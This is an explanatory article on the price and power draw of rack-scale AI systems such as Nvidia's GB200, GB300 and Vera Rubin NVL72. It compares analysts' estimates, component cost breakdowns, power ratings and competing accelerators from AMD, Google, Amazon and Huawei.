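# Cost and power draw of rack-scale AI training hardware

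## What is a rack-scale AI system, and what do its price and power figures count?

A rack-scale AI system is a cabinet of computing equipment, or a few joined cabinets, that its maker designs and sells as a single computer for training and running AI models. The best-known example is the chip company Nvidia's NVL72, which connects 72 graphics processors (GPUs) so that they work as one machine. Nvidia announced the first version, the GB200 NVL72, in March 2024 and has since added the GB300 and the Vera Rubin (VR200). Before the NVL72, the usual building block of an AI cluster was a server with eight GPUs.

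A GB200 NVL72 costs roughly three million dollars and draws roughly 120 kilowatts. Other figures for the same machine range from $30,000 to well over $90,000 per GPU, and from 1,200 to 2,600 watts per GPU, mostly because they include different equipment.

### The accelerator, its memory and its speed

An accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices). GPUs are the most common kind; Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are others. *How to Think About GPUs*, written by Google engineers, describes a modern GPU as essentially a set of cores that specialise in matrix multiplication, attached to fast memory. That memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor and supplies data much faster than ordinary memory can. Each GPU in a GB200 NVL72 has 186 gigabytes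 of usable HBM and can read it at 8 terabytes a second, according to *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a specification page from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis.

Speed is harder to state, because a chip works faster on shorter numbers. The same GPU peaks at 2,500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, 5,000 trillion on 8-bit and 10,000 trillion on 4-bit. Total processing performance (TPP) adjusts for this by multiplying the rate, in trillions, by the bit width, which gives 40,000 for this chip in all three formats. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists a 16-bit speed for Nvidia's older H100 that gives a TPP of about 15,800. On newer chips, TPP can differ between formats. Nvidia gives the Rubin GPU 4,000 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 17,500 trillion at 8 bits, so its TPP is either 64,000 or 140,000. Vendors also quote "sparse" speeds, which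 count the multiplications by zero that a chip skips. Counting these doubles the GB200 rack's 4-bit speed from 720 to 1,440 quadrillion operations a second.

### Scale-up and scale-out

One chip is nowhere near enough for a large model. Xu and colleagues estimated what it would take to train Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, in 60 days on Nvidia's B200, the Blackwell-generation GPU. The arithmetic calls for about 8,100 chips. Memory sets a much lower floor of 45 chips, enough to hold one copy of the model and its training state but no working space. (Meta reported using more than 16,000 H100s, not far from the 18,500 that the same formula gives for that chip.)

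Accelerators that share one copy of a model constantly exchange partial results and must wait for them. Groups that each hold a separate copy only need to reconcile their updates occasionally, so a slower connection is enough. The scale-up network is the very fast link among accelerators that work as one machine, and the accelerators on it form a scale-up domain. The scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, joins many such machines into a cluster.

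In the GB200 rack, Nvidia's scale-up link, NVLink, carries 900 gigabytes a second per GPU in each direction. The scale-out card beside each GPU carries 400 gigabits a second, or 50 gigabytes, which is an eighteenth as much. Spec sheets often list NVLink at 1.8 terabytes a second, which adds the two directions together.

A model that needed 45 GPUs per copy had to be spread over six eight-GPU servers, so part of its traffic crossed the scale-out network. A 72-GPU domain keeps that traffic on NVLink. *The Hot Chip is a Rack* (2025), a Hot Chips conference tutorial organised by five large technology companies, puts the bandwidth needed to split a single matrix operation across several GPUs in late 2026 at 1.8 terabytes a second per GPU, with delays under a microsecond. Keeping separate copies of a model synchronised takes 200 gigabytes a second or less and tolerates delays of up to milliseconds.

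The larger domain took the form of a rack because a plain copper cable reaches only about a metre at NVLink's signalling speed, so the GPUs and their switches have to sit close together. Packed that tightly, they produce more heat than air can comfortably remove. Nvidia also had a commercial reason, since it was moving from single chips to whole systems, which could win it a larger share of data-centre spending. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors, "Nvidia doesn't build chips, it builds data centers," according to Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia stock climbs as CFO says new chip to ship in 2024* (2024), based on a Reuters report.

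### Inside a GB200 NVL72

The computing happens in 18 flat drawers called compute trays. According to Nvidia's *Hardware*, a guide to the company's own-brand version of the rack, each tray holds four Blackwell GPUs and two Grace CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run the operating system. The tray also has four scale-out network cards, one per GPU, and some solid-state storage. Its processors sit on two boards, each with one CPU and two GPUs. Nvidia calls this board the GB200 Superchip, but "a GB200" can also mean one of its two GPUs or, loosely, the whole rack.

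Nine switch trays hold two NVLink switch chips each. Every switch chip has 72 ports and every GPU has 18, so each GPU has a line to each of the 18 switch chips and can reach any other GPU in one hop. The lines run through a copper backplane at the rear, made of four cable cartridges. Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024), in *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, counted 5,184 cables in the backplane, 72 per GPU. Nvidia chose copper over optical links largely to save money and power.

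Eight power shelves convert the building's alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts and feed it to a metal bar that supplies the trays. Each shelf can deliver 33 kilowatts, for a total of 264, but half of the shelves are backup, so the total is a poor guide to what the rack draws. Liquid runs through manifolds to cold plates on the CPUs and GPUs, while fans cool the network cards and drives. NVIDIA says the rack consumes about 120 kilowatts. For comparison, Patel and colleagues put a rack of general-purpose servers at up to 12 kilowatts and an air-cooled H100 rack at about 40.

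Many data centres could not supply 120 kilowatts to one cabinet, so Nvidia also offered the 72 GPUs as two racks of 36 cabled together. In July 2024 Patel and colleagues expected most customers to take the split version, but Lockwood, in later notes on the hardware, calls the single rack the mainstream one. In May 2024 HSBC estimated $1.8 million for a 36-GPU rack and $3 million for a 72-GPU rack, as TechSpot reported, so an old "price of a GB200 rack" could mean either.

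### What a price can cover

The narrowest price covers only the chip. Huang told CNBC in March 2024 that Blackwell would cost $30,000 to $40,000, then clarified that Nvidia would put the chip into larger systems and that prices would vary. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000*, Nvidia's website listed only servers and clusters, not the B200 by itself. The chip price is therefore better read as a notional share of a system's price than as the price of a product sold separately.

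HSBC estimated $60,000 to $70,000 for the board with one CPU and two GPUs, so each GPU accounts for at most $35,000. At that price, a rack's 36 boards come to between $2.2 and $2.5 million. A complete rack also includes switch trays, a backplane, power shelves and cooling. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the complete rack at $3.1 million for a typical hyperscaler, a very large cloud company such as Microsoft. Adding the rack's share of the cluster's networking, storage and other items raises the figure to $3.9 million.

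The broadest price covers the whole data centre and depends heavily on whether the computers are included. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site at $35 to $60 billion, including $12 to $20 billion for computing hardware. Morgan Stanley, in a report covered by Wccftech, assumed $660 million of infrastructure for a 100-megawatt site. That is only $6.6 billion per gigawatt, because the bank counted the GPUs separately.

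### What a power figure can cover

Thermal design power (TDP) is the sustained power that a chip or rack is designed to draw and its cooling is designed to remove. Measured draw can differ from this rating. Each of the 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack has a TDP of 1,200 watts, for a total of 86 kilowatts. The rack's 120-kilowatt rating also includes the CPUs, switches, network cards and fans, so the rack is rated at 1,667 watts per GPU.

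Both numbers are right, and other sources give figures between and above them. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) starts from the same 120 kilowatts, subtracts 1.7 kilowatts for each of the nine switch trays because it counts the switches separately, and arrives at 1,454 watts per GPU. SemiAnalysis uses an "all-in" figure of 1,870 watts, which includes a share of the cooling.

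Provisioned power is the power an operator reserves for a rack when planning a site. NVIDIA gives 125 kilowatts for the GB200 NVL72. Vertiv's *6x 1.2MW NVIDIA DGX SuperPODs* (2024), a reference design from a maker of power and cooling equipment, allows 130 kilowatts per GPU rack, plus 14 for an accompanying support rack. The total is close to the 150 kilowatts per GPU rack in NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, which needs 1.2 megawatts for eight GPU racks and their network, storage and management equipment. Provisioned power can also be lower than the rating. In August 2026 NVIDIA reported that software which moves unused power between racks had cut the reservation to 90 kilowatts in tests that ran a finished model rather than training one.

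The last power use to count is the facility's overhead. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. In NVIDIA's example of a 100-megawatt site, 20 megawatts go to facility overhead. If the other 80 all reach the equipment, the PUE is 1.25, and a rack with a 150-kilowatt allowance draws 187.5 kilowatts from the grid.

The table gives figures for one GB200 NVL72 at each of these layers. If every rack takes those 187.5 kilowatts, as assumed in the data-centre row, a gigawatt supports about 5,300 racks, or 384,000 GPUs.

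| What the figure covers | GB200 figure | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| **Price** | | |
| Bare chip (Huang, March 2024) | $30,000–40,000 | $30,000–40,000 |
| Board, one CPU and two GPUs (HSBC, May 2024) | $60,000–70,000 | $30,000–35,000 |
| Complete rack (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) | $3.1 million | $43,000 |
| Rack with cluster network and storage (same) | $3.9 million | $54,000 |
| Whole data centre, computers included (2026) | $35–60 billion per gigawatt | $91,000–156,000 |
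| **Power** | | |
| Chip TDP | 1,200 W | 1,200 W |
| Rack rating | 120 kW | 1,667 W |
| Provisioned, rack alone | 125–130 kW | 1,736–1,806 W |
| Provisioned, with support equipment | 150 kW | 2,083 W |
| Facility, at a PUE of 1.25 | 187.5 kW | 2,604 W |

The price rows have different dates and sources, so small gaps between them mean little. The large gaps are real, and they cause the largest errors when someone divides a figure from one layer by a figure from another. Dividing a gigawatt by the chip's 1,200 watts gives 833,000 GPUs, more than twice what the facility row allows. NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 of the newer Rubin GPUs, or 2,500 watts each, and that count relies on its power-sharing software. Dollars per watt also depend on the layer, since $3.9 million is $45 per watt of chip TDP but $21 per watt of grid power.

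### The main systems

Other makers also sell large scale-up domains, though their sizes are not directly comparable. In an NVL72, every GPU is one switch hop from every other. Google's TPU v4 linked chips in a three-dimensional grid, with optical connections between racks, so a message might have to pass through several chips. Xu and colleagues argue that a domain should be judged by how many accelerators can sustain the bandwidth and delay a job needs, not by how many chips are attached. Google's current pods have 9,216 chips, according to mlkan in *The Biggest Difference Between GPUs vs TPUs*. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) describes Huawei's CloudMatrix384, which joins 384 Ascend accelerators and 192 CPUs. AMD's MI300X, by contrast, came in servers of eight. Amazon connects its Trainium 2 chips with its own scale-up link, NeuronLink.

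For the AMD, Google and Huawei systems, the memory column is the number of chips times the HBM per chip that Xu and colleagues list.

| Maker | System | Year | Accelerators per scale-up domain | HBM per domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | GB200 NVL72 | 2024 | 72 | 13.4 TB |
| Nvidia | GB300 NVL72 | 2025 | 72 | 20 TB |
| Nvidia | Vera Rubin NVL72 (VR200) | 2026 | 72 | 20.7 TB |
| AMD | MI300X server | 2024 | 8 | 1.5 TB |
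| Google | TPU v7 pod | 2025 | 9,216 | about 1,900 TB |
| Huawei | CloudMatrix384 | 2025 | 384 | about 49 TB |

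## How much does a rack cost?

Nvidia has never confirmed a list price for any NVL72, according to Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*, so the known prices come from analysts, people in the supply chain and a few buyers. A large cloud company pays a little over $3 million for a GB200 rack and about $4 million for a GB300. The best estimate for a Vera Rubin rack is close to $8 million, but that figure is much less certain. Smaller buyers pay more. These prices cover the complete rack, but not the network that joins racks into a cluster or the building.

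### GB200 and GB300

A reasonable estimate for the price of a GB200 rack is $3.1 to $3.5 million. Epoch AI, a research institute, has collected many of the available figures. The lowest is from HSBC's analysts, at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU, though the bank had estimated $3 million in May 2024, before the racks were widely available. SemiAnalysis put the range at $3.2 to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, depending on whether the buyer is a hyperscaler or a neocloud, a newer firm that mainly rents out accelerators. Patel and Nishball's August 2025 figure of $3.1 million for a typical hyperscaler is also SemiAnalysis's work, so it doesn't independently confirm that range. The $2.8 to $3.4 million that a source with knowledge of the matter gave Tom's Hardware in March 2026 is closer to an independent check.

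Nvidia earns less per GPU than the price of a rack divided by its 72 GPUs. Epoch AI assumes $33,000 to $42,000 of compute revenue per GB200 GPU, because Nvidia books part of the rack's price as networking revenue and server makers or hyperscalers supply some of the ordinary parts.

Prices for the GB300 vary much more, from $3 million to $6.5 million. It probably costs more than the GB200 mainly because each GPU has about 100 gigabytes more memory. Epoch AI estimates that this memory costs Nvidia $15 a gigabyte, or $1,500 per GPU, and assumes a 75% gross margin, so the buyer pays about $6,000 more per GPU. That adds about $430,000 for a rack of 72 GPUs. Adding this to SemiAnalysis's price range for the GB200 gives a GB300 price of $3.6 to $3.9 million.

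Two reports give almost the same price. Apple, which Epoch AI notes is not a hyperscale buyer of AI compute, reportedly paid $3.7 to $4 million per rack. In May 2026, Morgan Stanley estimated that hyperscalers pay about $4 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. HSBC's estimate is lower, at $3 million, but that is 15% above its $2.6 million estimate for the GB200, a similar increase from a lower base.

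The most direct evidence comes from purchase orders that Data Gravity reviewed in August 2026 for *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), published on the site of the venture-capital firm Wing. In these orders, a GB300 rack cost just under $5 million, or about $69,000 per GPU. A version with its own coolant distribution unit, which circulates the liquid through the rack, cost about $32,000 more. Data Gravity altered the figures slightly to protect the buyer's identity. The orders were small, and Data Gravity expects hyperscalers to pay less, which is consistent with Morgan Stanley's figure of $4 million.

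The outlier is the $6 to $6.5 million per GB300 rack, or $83,000 to $90,000 per GPU, that a source gave Tom's Hardware in March 2026. The same source priced the GB200 at about half as much, although the two racks hold the same number of GPUs. The source's quotes for Vera Rubin started at $5 million, so the GB300 could have cost more than its successor. Tom's Hardware described the GB300 as optimised for inference (running finished models) but did not say how much that added to the price. Bundled external storage, networking and a long support contract could explain part of the gap, as could a reseller's markup during a shortage. Even so, Data Gravity's estimate for a rack installed and working in an existing data centre is only $5.7 million. A later article by the same writer used Morgan Stanley's figure of $4 million.

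### The rising estimates for Vera Rubin

In late March 2026, suppliers were quoting $5 to $7 million for a Vera Rubin NVL72, or $69,000 to $97,000 per GPU, according to the same Tom's Hardware source. The price includes about $1 million of flash storage, while the GB200 rack had almost none. The $8.8 million in the article's full headline is the top of a range for a later machine, Rubin Ultra.

In May, Morgan Stanley estimated that a hyperscaler would pay $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack, or $108,000 per GPU. Tom's Hardware's headline wrongly called this purchase price the cost "to build" the rack. The part that goes to Nvidia includes a planned $55,000 for each Rubin GPU and $5,000 for each Vera CPU.

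Bernstein's analysts gave a higher estimate of $9.1 million, or $126,000 per GPU, in a note of 8 June, which 卜 summarised in Chinese for the financial news site Wallstreetcn in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. They argued that the widely quoted figure of about $8 million used outdated memory prices. They expect the price of the newest high-bandwidth memory to rise from about $17 a gigabyte to about $53 by 2027, when most Vera Rubin racks will ship, and expect Nvidia to pass the increase on.

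Memory and storage account for nearly all of the $1.3 million gap between the two banks' estimates. Both banks assume $55,000 per GPU, but Bernstein puts memory and storage at $3.2 million, compared with about $2 million at the older prices. The $7.8 million estimate is therefore the better guide to a rack delivered in 2026, and the $9.1 million estimate is the better guide to one delivered in 2027 if Bernstein is right about memory. Bernstein also suggested that Nvidia may ship racks with less CPU memory and let customers add more later, which would lower the purchase price without changing the GPUs.

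Estimates had been rising until July. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million*, reported that BofA Global Research expects an average selling price of $6 million per Vera Rubin rack and about $3 million per Blackwell rack. An average selling price is a seller's revenue divided by units sold, so BofA's figure may leave out storage and other parts bought from other suppliers. BofA also assumed that high-bandwidth memory costs $18.40 a gigabyte, which is close to Bernstein's current price and far below Bernstein's forecast. BofA and Morgan Stanley both estimate that the new rack costs about twice as much as the one before it.

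*NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that by July 2026 Vera Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. At the end of October, Nvidia still had not confirmed a price for the racks, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Wanted 30,000 Nvidia Racks but May Get 20,000*.

SpaceX's $40 billion lease can't be used to estimate the price of a Vera Rubin rack, because the company has not linked the lease to its expected rack deliveries. SpaceX announced the lease, which covers GPUs and related equipment and is worth about $40 billion, on 26 October. Separately, Jeff Pu of GF Securities estimated that SpaceX would receive about 20,000 Vera Rubin racks in 2027, out of a world supply of 96,000. Dividing the value of the lease by the number of racks gives $2 million a rack, less than anyone has estimated even for a GB200. At $7.8 million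 each, 20,000 racks would cost $156 billion, and $40 billion would buy about 5,100.

IREN, a data-centre operator, agreed in May 2026 to pay Dell about $1.6 billion for Blackwell systems, according to CNA's *IREN to buy Blackwell systems from Dell for about $1.6 billion*. The order is for air-cooled servers, not NVL72 racks, and the price covers GPUs, servers, storage, networking, integration and warranties. IREN gave no GPU count, but Verdict's *Data centre operator IREN signs $1.6bn Dell deal for Blackwell systems* reports that the systems will occupy around 60 megawatts of data-centre capacity.

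Firmus and Sharon AI, two neoclouds described in NDTV Profit's *Explained*, both plan on about 2,100 watts of site capacity per GPU. As a rough estimate, IREN's 60 megawatts would hold about 28,000 GPUs at that rate, at about $56,000 each. Air cooling usually takes more power than liquid cooling, so the real count is probably lower and the price per GPU higher. The $56,000 is for a working installation and is comparable to Patel and Nishball's all-in figure for a GB200 rack with its network and storage, which works out to $54,000 per GPU.

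### Rubin Ultra is still a forecast

BofA estimates that the next machine, Rubin Ultra, will cost $21 million per rack, or about $146,000 per GPU. Its cabinet is larger and holds 144 GPUs instead of 72, each with 576 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as a Rubin GPU. Nvidia has also called this design NVL576, counting the four silicon dies in each GPU package separately. Dividing the rack cost by 576 gives about $36,000 per die, not per GPU.

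The March reports collected by Tom's Hardware put the same rack at $7 to $8.8 million, or $49,000 to $61,000 per GPU. These figures now look far too low, because Morgan Stanley's price for an ordinary Rubin GPU alone falls within that per-GPU range. The reports appeared before the Rubin Ultra chip had reached its final design stage, when Tom's Hardware expected systems in the second half of 2028, and the $21 million figure could be just as wrong.

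The table sets out the Nvidia estimates. All are for complete racks.

| System | Origin and date | Buyer or scope | Rack price | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | HSBC, undated | Not specified | $2.6 million | $36,000 |
| GB200 NVL72 | Patel and Nishball, August 2025 | Typical hyperscaler | $3.1 million | $43,000 |
| GB200 NVL72 | SemiAnalysis, undated | Hyperscalers and neoclouds | $3.2–3.5 million | $44,000–49,000 |
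| GB300 NVL72 | HSBC, undated | Not specified | $3 million | $42,000 |
| GB300 NVL72 | Press report, undated | Apple | $3.7–4 million | $51,000–56,000 |
| GB300 NVL72 | Morgan Stanley, May 2026 | Hyperscaler | about $4 million | $56,000 |
| GB300 NVL72 | Data Gravity, August 2026 | Small orders | just under $5 million | $69,000 |
| GB300 NVL72 | Tom's Hardware, March 2026 | Not specified; outlier | $6–6.5 million | $83,000–90,000 |
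| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Tom's Hardware, March 2026 | Quotes, storage included | $5–7 million | $69,000–97,000 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Morgan Stanley, May 2026 | Hyperscaler, storage included | $7.8 million | $108,000 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Bernstein, June 2026 | Memory at 2027 prices, storage included | $9.1 million | $126,000 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | BofA, July 2026 | Average selling price | $6 million | $83,000 |
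| Rubin Ultra, 144 GPUs | BofA, July 2026 | Forecast | $21 million | $146,000 |

### AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei

The best-documented prices for the other makers are for single chips. AMD's are the most comparable to Nvidia's because both companies sell their accelerators on the open market. Epoch AI puts the MI300X at $10,000 to $15,000, the MI350X at $22,000 to $25,000 and the MI355X at $25,000 to $30,000, based on analysts and press reports. The list does not include the next generation of chips, which AMD uses in Helios, its first rack of 72 GPUs. At MI355X prices, 72 GPUs would cost $1.8 to $2.2 million. This is a lower bound on the price of Helios, which has newer chips and includes other equipment.

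Google and Amazon do not buy their accelerators in that market. Google designs the TPU, and Broadcom, a chip company, turns the design into a product and arranges its manufacture. To estimate what Google pays for a seventh-generation TPU, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, which comes to $4,600 to $5,500, and then applies Broadcom's gross margin, probably about 60%. At that margin, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 sells for $2,500. This gives a price of about $12,000, with a range of $9,800 to $14,700. The Information also reported $12,000 and one analyst estimated $13,000, but a semiconductor research firm put it at $8,000.

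A full pod of 9,216 chips would therefore contain about $111 million of TPUs. That excludes the host computers, racks and cooling, as well as the network linking the chips, which Broadcom bills separately.

Amazon's Trainium2 is cheaper still. SemiAnalysis estimates that each chip costs Amazon about $4,000, according to Epoch AI, so the 64 chips in an UltraServer, Amazon's scale-up system, would cost about $256,000. Amazon owns Annapurna Labs, which designs the chip, and its outside partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from the TPU.

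Seventy-two TPUs would cost Google $864,000, compared with $4 million for a GB300 rack. But the TPU figure is a procurement cost, which is what Google pays its suppliers for a chip it designed itself, while the Nvidia figure is the market price of a complete machine. The Nvidia price includes the company's profit. Nvidia keeps roughly three-quarters of its chip revenue as gross margin and pays its engineers out of that margin. Google and Amazon also pay for chip design, but they record that expense elsewhere in their accounts.

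Epoch AI's production cost figures allow a fairer comparison. Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make (range $5,700 to $7,300), so the TPU costs roughly 80% as much to make. For buyers, the TPU seems to cost only 30% to 40% as much, at $12,000 against the $30,000 to $40,000 that Huang gave for Blackwell.

Amazon saves money on Trainium2 by avoiding Nvidia's margin, but the chip does not appear cheaper to produce than Nvidia's B200 for the same peak performance. Epoch AI counts about 1.5 Trainium2 chips as one H100-equivalent, the amount of compute with the same peak performance as an Nvidia H100. Amazon therefore pays about $6,000 per H100-equivalent, far less than the $25,600 that Epoch AI takes as the average price of an H100-class GPU in 2025. Nvidia, however, spends only about $2,800 per H100-equivalent to make a B200, which has roughly 2.3 times the H100's peak performance. Outside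 customers do not get the procurement cost either, so an AI company that rents TPUs from Google pays a cloud price that includes whatever Google adds.

Huawei's prices are the hardest to estimate. Epoch AI estimates its Ascend chips from analysts' shipment counts, not prices, so that method gives no cost for the 384-chip CloudMatrix or Huawei's Atlas systems. The prices of other chips sold in China give some idea of Huawei's market. Nvidia's H20, a version of the H100 weakened to comply with American export rules, cost $12,000 to $15,000 in early 2024. Epoch AI divided the 2025 revenue of Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, by its unit sales and got about $8,500 for its Siyuan 590. That chip has 0.26 of an H100's performance, so the price is about $33,000 per H100-equivalent. Chinese buyers who could not get Nvidia's best chips were paying more for each unit of compute than buyers elsewhere,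 so it would be unwise to assume that domestic chips are cheap when estimating the price of a CloudMatrix.

### Why buyers of the same rack pay different prices

The most obvious reason prices differ is the size of the buyer. SemiAnalysis's range for the GB200 implies a gap of about 9% between the lowest and highest prices buyers pay. For the GB300, the gap between Morgan Stanley's hyperscaler price and Data Gravity's price for small orders is about 25%, though some of that may reflect the three months between the estimates. Patel and Nishball compared hyperscalers, large neoclouds and emerging neoclouds, and found that the all-in capital cost per GPU of a GB200 rack was 1.6 to 1.7 times that of an H100 for all three. Small buyers' proportional disadvantage therefore seems to have stayed about the same from the H100 to the GB200.

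AMD's customers show the same pattern. Citi estimates that Microsoft pays about $10,000 for an MI300X, as cited by Epoch AI. That is the bottom of the price range for that chip. *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters* (Morgan, 2026) reported a further deal between the two companies in July 2026.

A low quote may also cover less. Tom's Hardware's source warned that many prices circulating online are those of the original design manufacturer, the contract firm that builds the machine, and don't include a proper warranty. The warranty matters because the rack's NVLink backplane was still unreliable in 2025 even after extensive testing, according to Patel and Nishball. In the orders that Data Gravity saw, the buyer was responsible for the rack from the seller's loading dock, and getting it running accounted for the roughly $700,000 difference between the purchase price and the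 $5.7 million installed cost.

Until recently, hyperscalers could also save money by designing their own boards and cooling around Nvidia's chips and hiring a manufacturer to build them. For Vera Rubin, Nvidia reportedly plans to supply finished compute trays, with processors, memory, network cards, power delivery and cooling already in place. Those trays could account for about 90% of a server's cost, so manufacturers would compete only on the remainder, and buyers would have little to negotiate except Nvidia's price. Buyers already had little room to negotiate in the GB300 orders, where Nvidia's content exceeded 92% of the rack's value.

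Price differences due to storage and memory are easy to mistake for discounts. A quote for a 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack may or may not include the usual $1 million of flash storage, and the gap between quotes will widen if Nvidia offers racks with less CPU memory.

The price can rise or fall depending on the delivery date. Epoch AI's average price for H100-class GPUs fell from about $30,700 in 2023, when buyers were reportedly struggling to get any, to $25,600 in 2025. Bernstein expects later Vera Rubin racks to cost more because memory will cost more. Signing early protects a buyer from an increase only if the contract fixes the price, and Bernstein thinks Nvidia will probably adjust its prices as its own costs change.

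Nvidia has begun to guarantee selected neoclouds a minimum revenue on the GPUs it supplies, according to a Goldman Sachs note of 31 July 2026 reported by NDTV Profit. If a neocloud cannot rent the GPUs out, Nvidia covers the shortfall. In return, Nvidia takes a share of the neocloud's revenue above a set level. Two firms could therefore pay the same price for a rack while one of them carries much less risk and gives up part of its future income.

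IREN will use the $1.6 billion of Dell equipment to provide a cloud service to Nvidia under a five-year contract worth about $3.4 billion, and Nvidia holds a warrant to invest up to $2.1 billion in IREN. The price on the Dell order is real, but it is only one of several payments between companies that depend on one another.

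## What makes up the price of a rack?

The 72 GPUs account for about half the price of a Vera Rubin rack, and memory and storage for a quarter to a third. Networking is the next largest share. Circuit boards, cooling, power supplies and final assembly together make up only about 4%. These are shares of the price a cloud company pays. The shares of production cost are quite different, because Nvidia sells its GPUs for roughly four times what they cost to make.

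### Two breakdowns of the same rack

Morgan Stanley's *Analysis of Rubin rack BOM, component content, and ODM value-added* (2026) gives the fullest breakdown and covers both the GB300 and the Vera Rubin. Its figures are purchase prices, as PC Gamer noted in *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*, so they include Nvidia's profit. The bank nevertheless calls its list a bill of materials, which normally means an itemised estimate of what the parts cost. Bernstein's breakdown, which 卜 reported, has fewer lines but more detail on memory and networking.

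| Millions of dollars per rack | GB300, Morgan Stanley | Vera Rubin, Morgan Stanley | Vera Rubin, Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 GPUs | 2.52 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| 36 CPUs | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Memory and storage | 0.37 | 2.00 | 3.2 |
| Networking | 0.33 | 0.72 | 1.27 |
| Circuit boards, chip substrates, capacitors | 0.05 | 0.14 | no figure |
| Cooling | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Power | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
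| Rack assembly | 0.02 | 0.03 | no figure |
| Others or unlisted | 0.40 | 0.62 | about 0.2 |
| **Total** | **3.99** | **7.80** | **9.1** |

Morgan Stanley's line items add up exactly to its total only because they include $623,278 of undescribed "Others", 8% of the price. Bernstein's line items add up to about $8.9 million, leaving about $0.2 million of its $9.1 million total unexplained.

According to Morgan Stanley, the new rack costs $3.8 million more than the old one, and each GPU costs $55,000, up from $35,000. Memory accounts for $1.6 million of the increase, GPUs for $1.4 million and networking chips for $0.4 million.

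The banks' networking figures differ partly because they cover different parts. Morgan Stanley's line covers only chips, including 36 NVLink switch chips at $4,000 each. Bernstein also includes $0.24 million for cables and $0.38 million for the backplane and related parts, which Morgan Stanley probably has under "Others". Another $0.2 million in Bernstein's line is for Spectrum-X switches, which join racks into a cluster. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes the newest Spectrum switches as separate from the rack, so that item arguably belongs in the price of the cluster.

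Circuit boards have more than tripled in cost, from $35,100 to $116,730, but make up only 1.5% of the rack's price. Cables inside the compute trays had been the main point of failure in assembling the GB200 and GB300, according to Chu and colleagues, so Nvidia replaced them with boards that plug into one another. Each tray now has a $1,500 midplane, a board across its middle that the GB300 did not need. The main compute board also costs more than twice as much as before.

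The banks' cooling estimates differ partly because they count different equipment. Morgan Stanley's $72,080 leaves out a $50,000 coolant distribution unit that stands beside the rack. Including it gives about $122,000, closer to Bernstein's $160,000. The power cost listed for a rack can also fall without saving the buyer money, because at least one large American cloud company is moving the power equipment into a separate rack.

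### How much of the price is memory?

The GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack have 20.7 terabytes of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. The CPUs have up to 54 terabytes of LPDDR5X, a slower and normally cheaper memory that comes on removable modules called SOCAMMs. The rack also has flash storage, which keeps data when the power is off.

At $16.60 a gigabyte, the price Bernstein gave for mid-2026, 20,700 gigabytes of HBM cost about $0.34 million. At $53 a gigabyte, Bernstein's forecast for 2027, the same memory would cost about $1.1 million.

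Bernstein used the higher HBM price because it was pricing racks for delivery in 2027. Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that Bernstein's analysts said the lower price would bring their total close to Morgan Stanley's. At $16.60, Bernstein's total falls by about $0.75 million, from $9.1 million to about $8.35 million. The difference in HBM prices therefore explains more than half of the $1.3 million gap between the banks.

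Bernstein may also have counted the HBM twice. Epoch AI notes in its work on chip components that a finished GPU already contains its HBM, and NVIDIA lists 288 gigabytes of HBM4 as part of each Rubin GPU. Epoch AI's GB300 estimate likewise included the extra memory in the GPU's price. A $55,000 price for a Rubin GPU would therefore normally include the HBM, so a separate $1.09 million line for it would be a mistake.

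Bernstein's total is right only if its $55,000 GPU price excludes HBM, which would be an unusual way to price a GPU. If the $55,000 includes HBM and Nvidia doesn't raise its price, the rack costs about $8 million. If it includes HBM at the 2026 price and Nvidia charges extra for the increase, the rack costs about $8.8 million. This last reading fits best with Bernstein's expectation that Nvidia will pass on higher memory costs.

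Published accounts also disagree about what Morgan Stanley's $2 million memory line contains. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, took it to be HBM4 and LPDDR5X together. Zafar, writing for the same site, thought it covered only memory outside the GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* described it as LPDDR5X plus about $1 million of flash storage, and treated the HBM on the GPUs separately.

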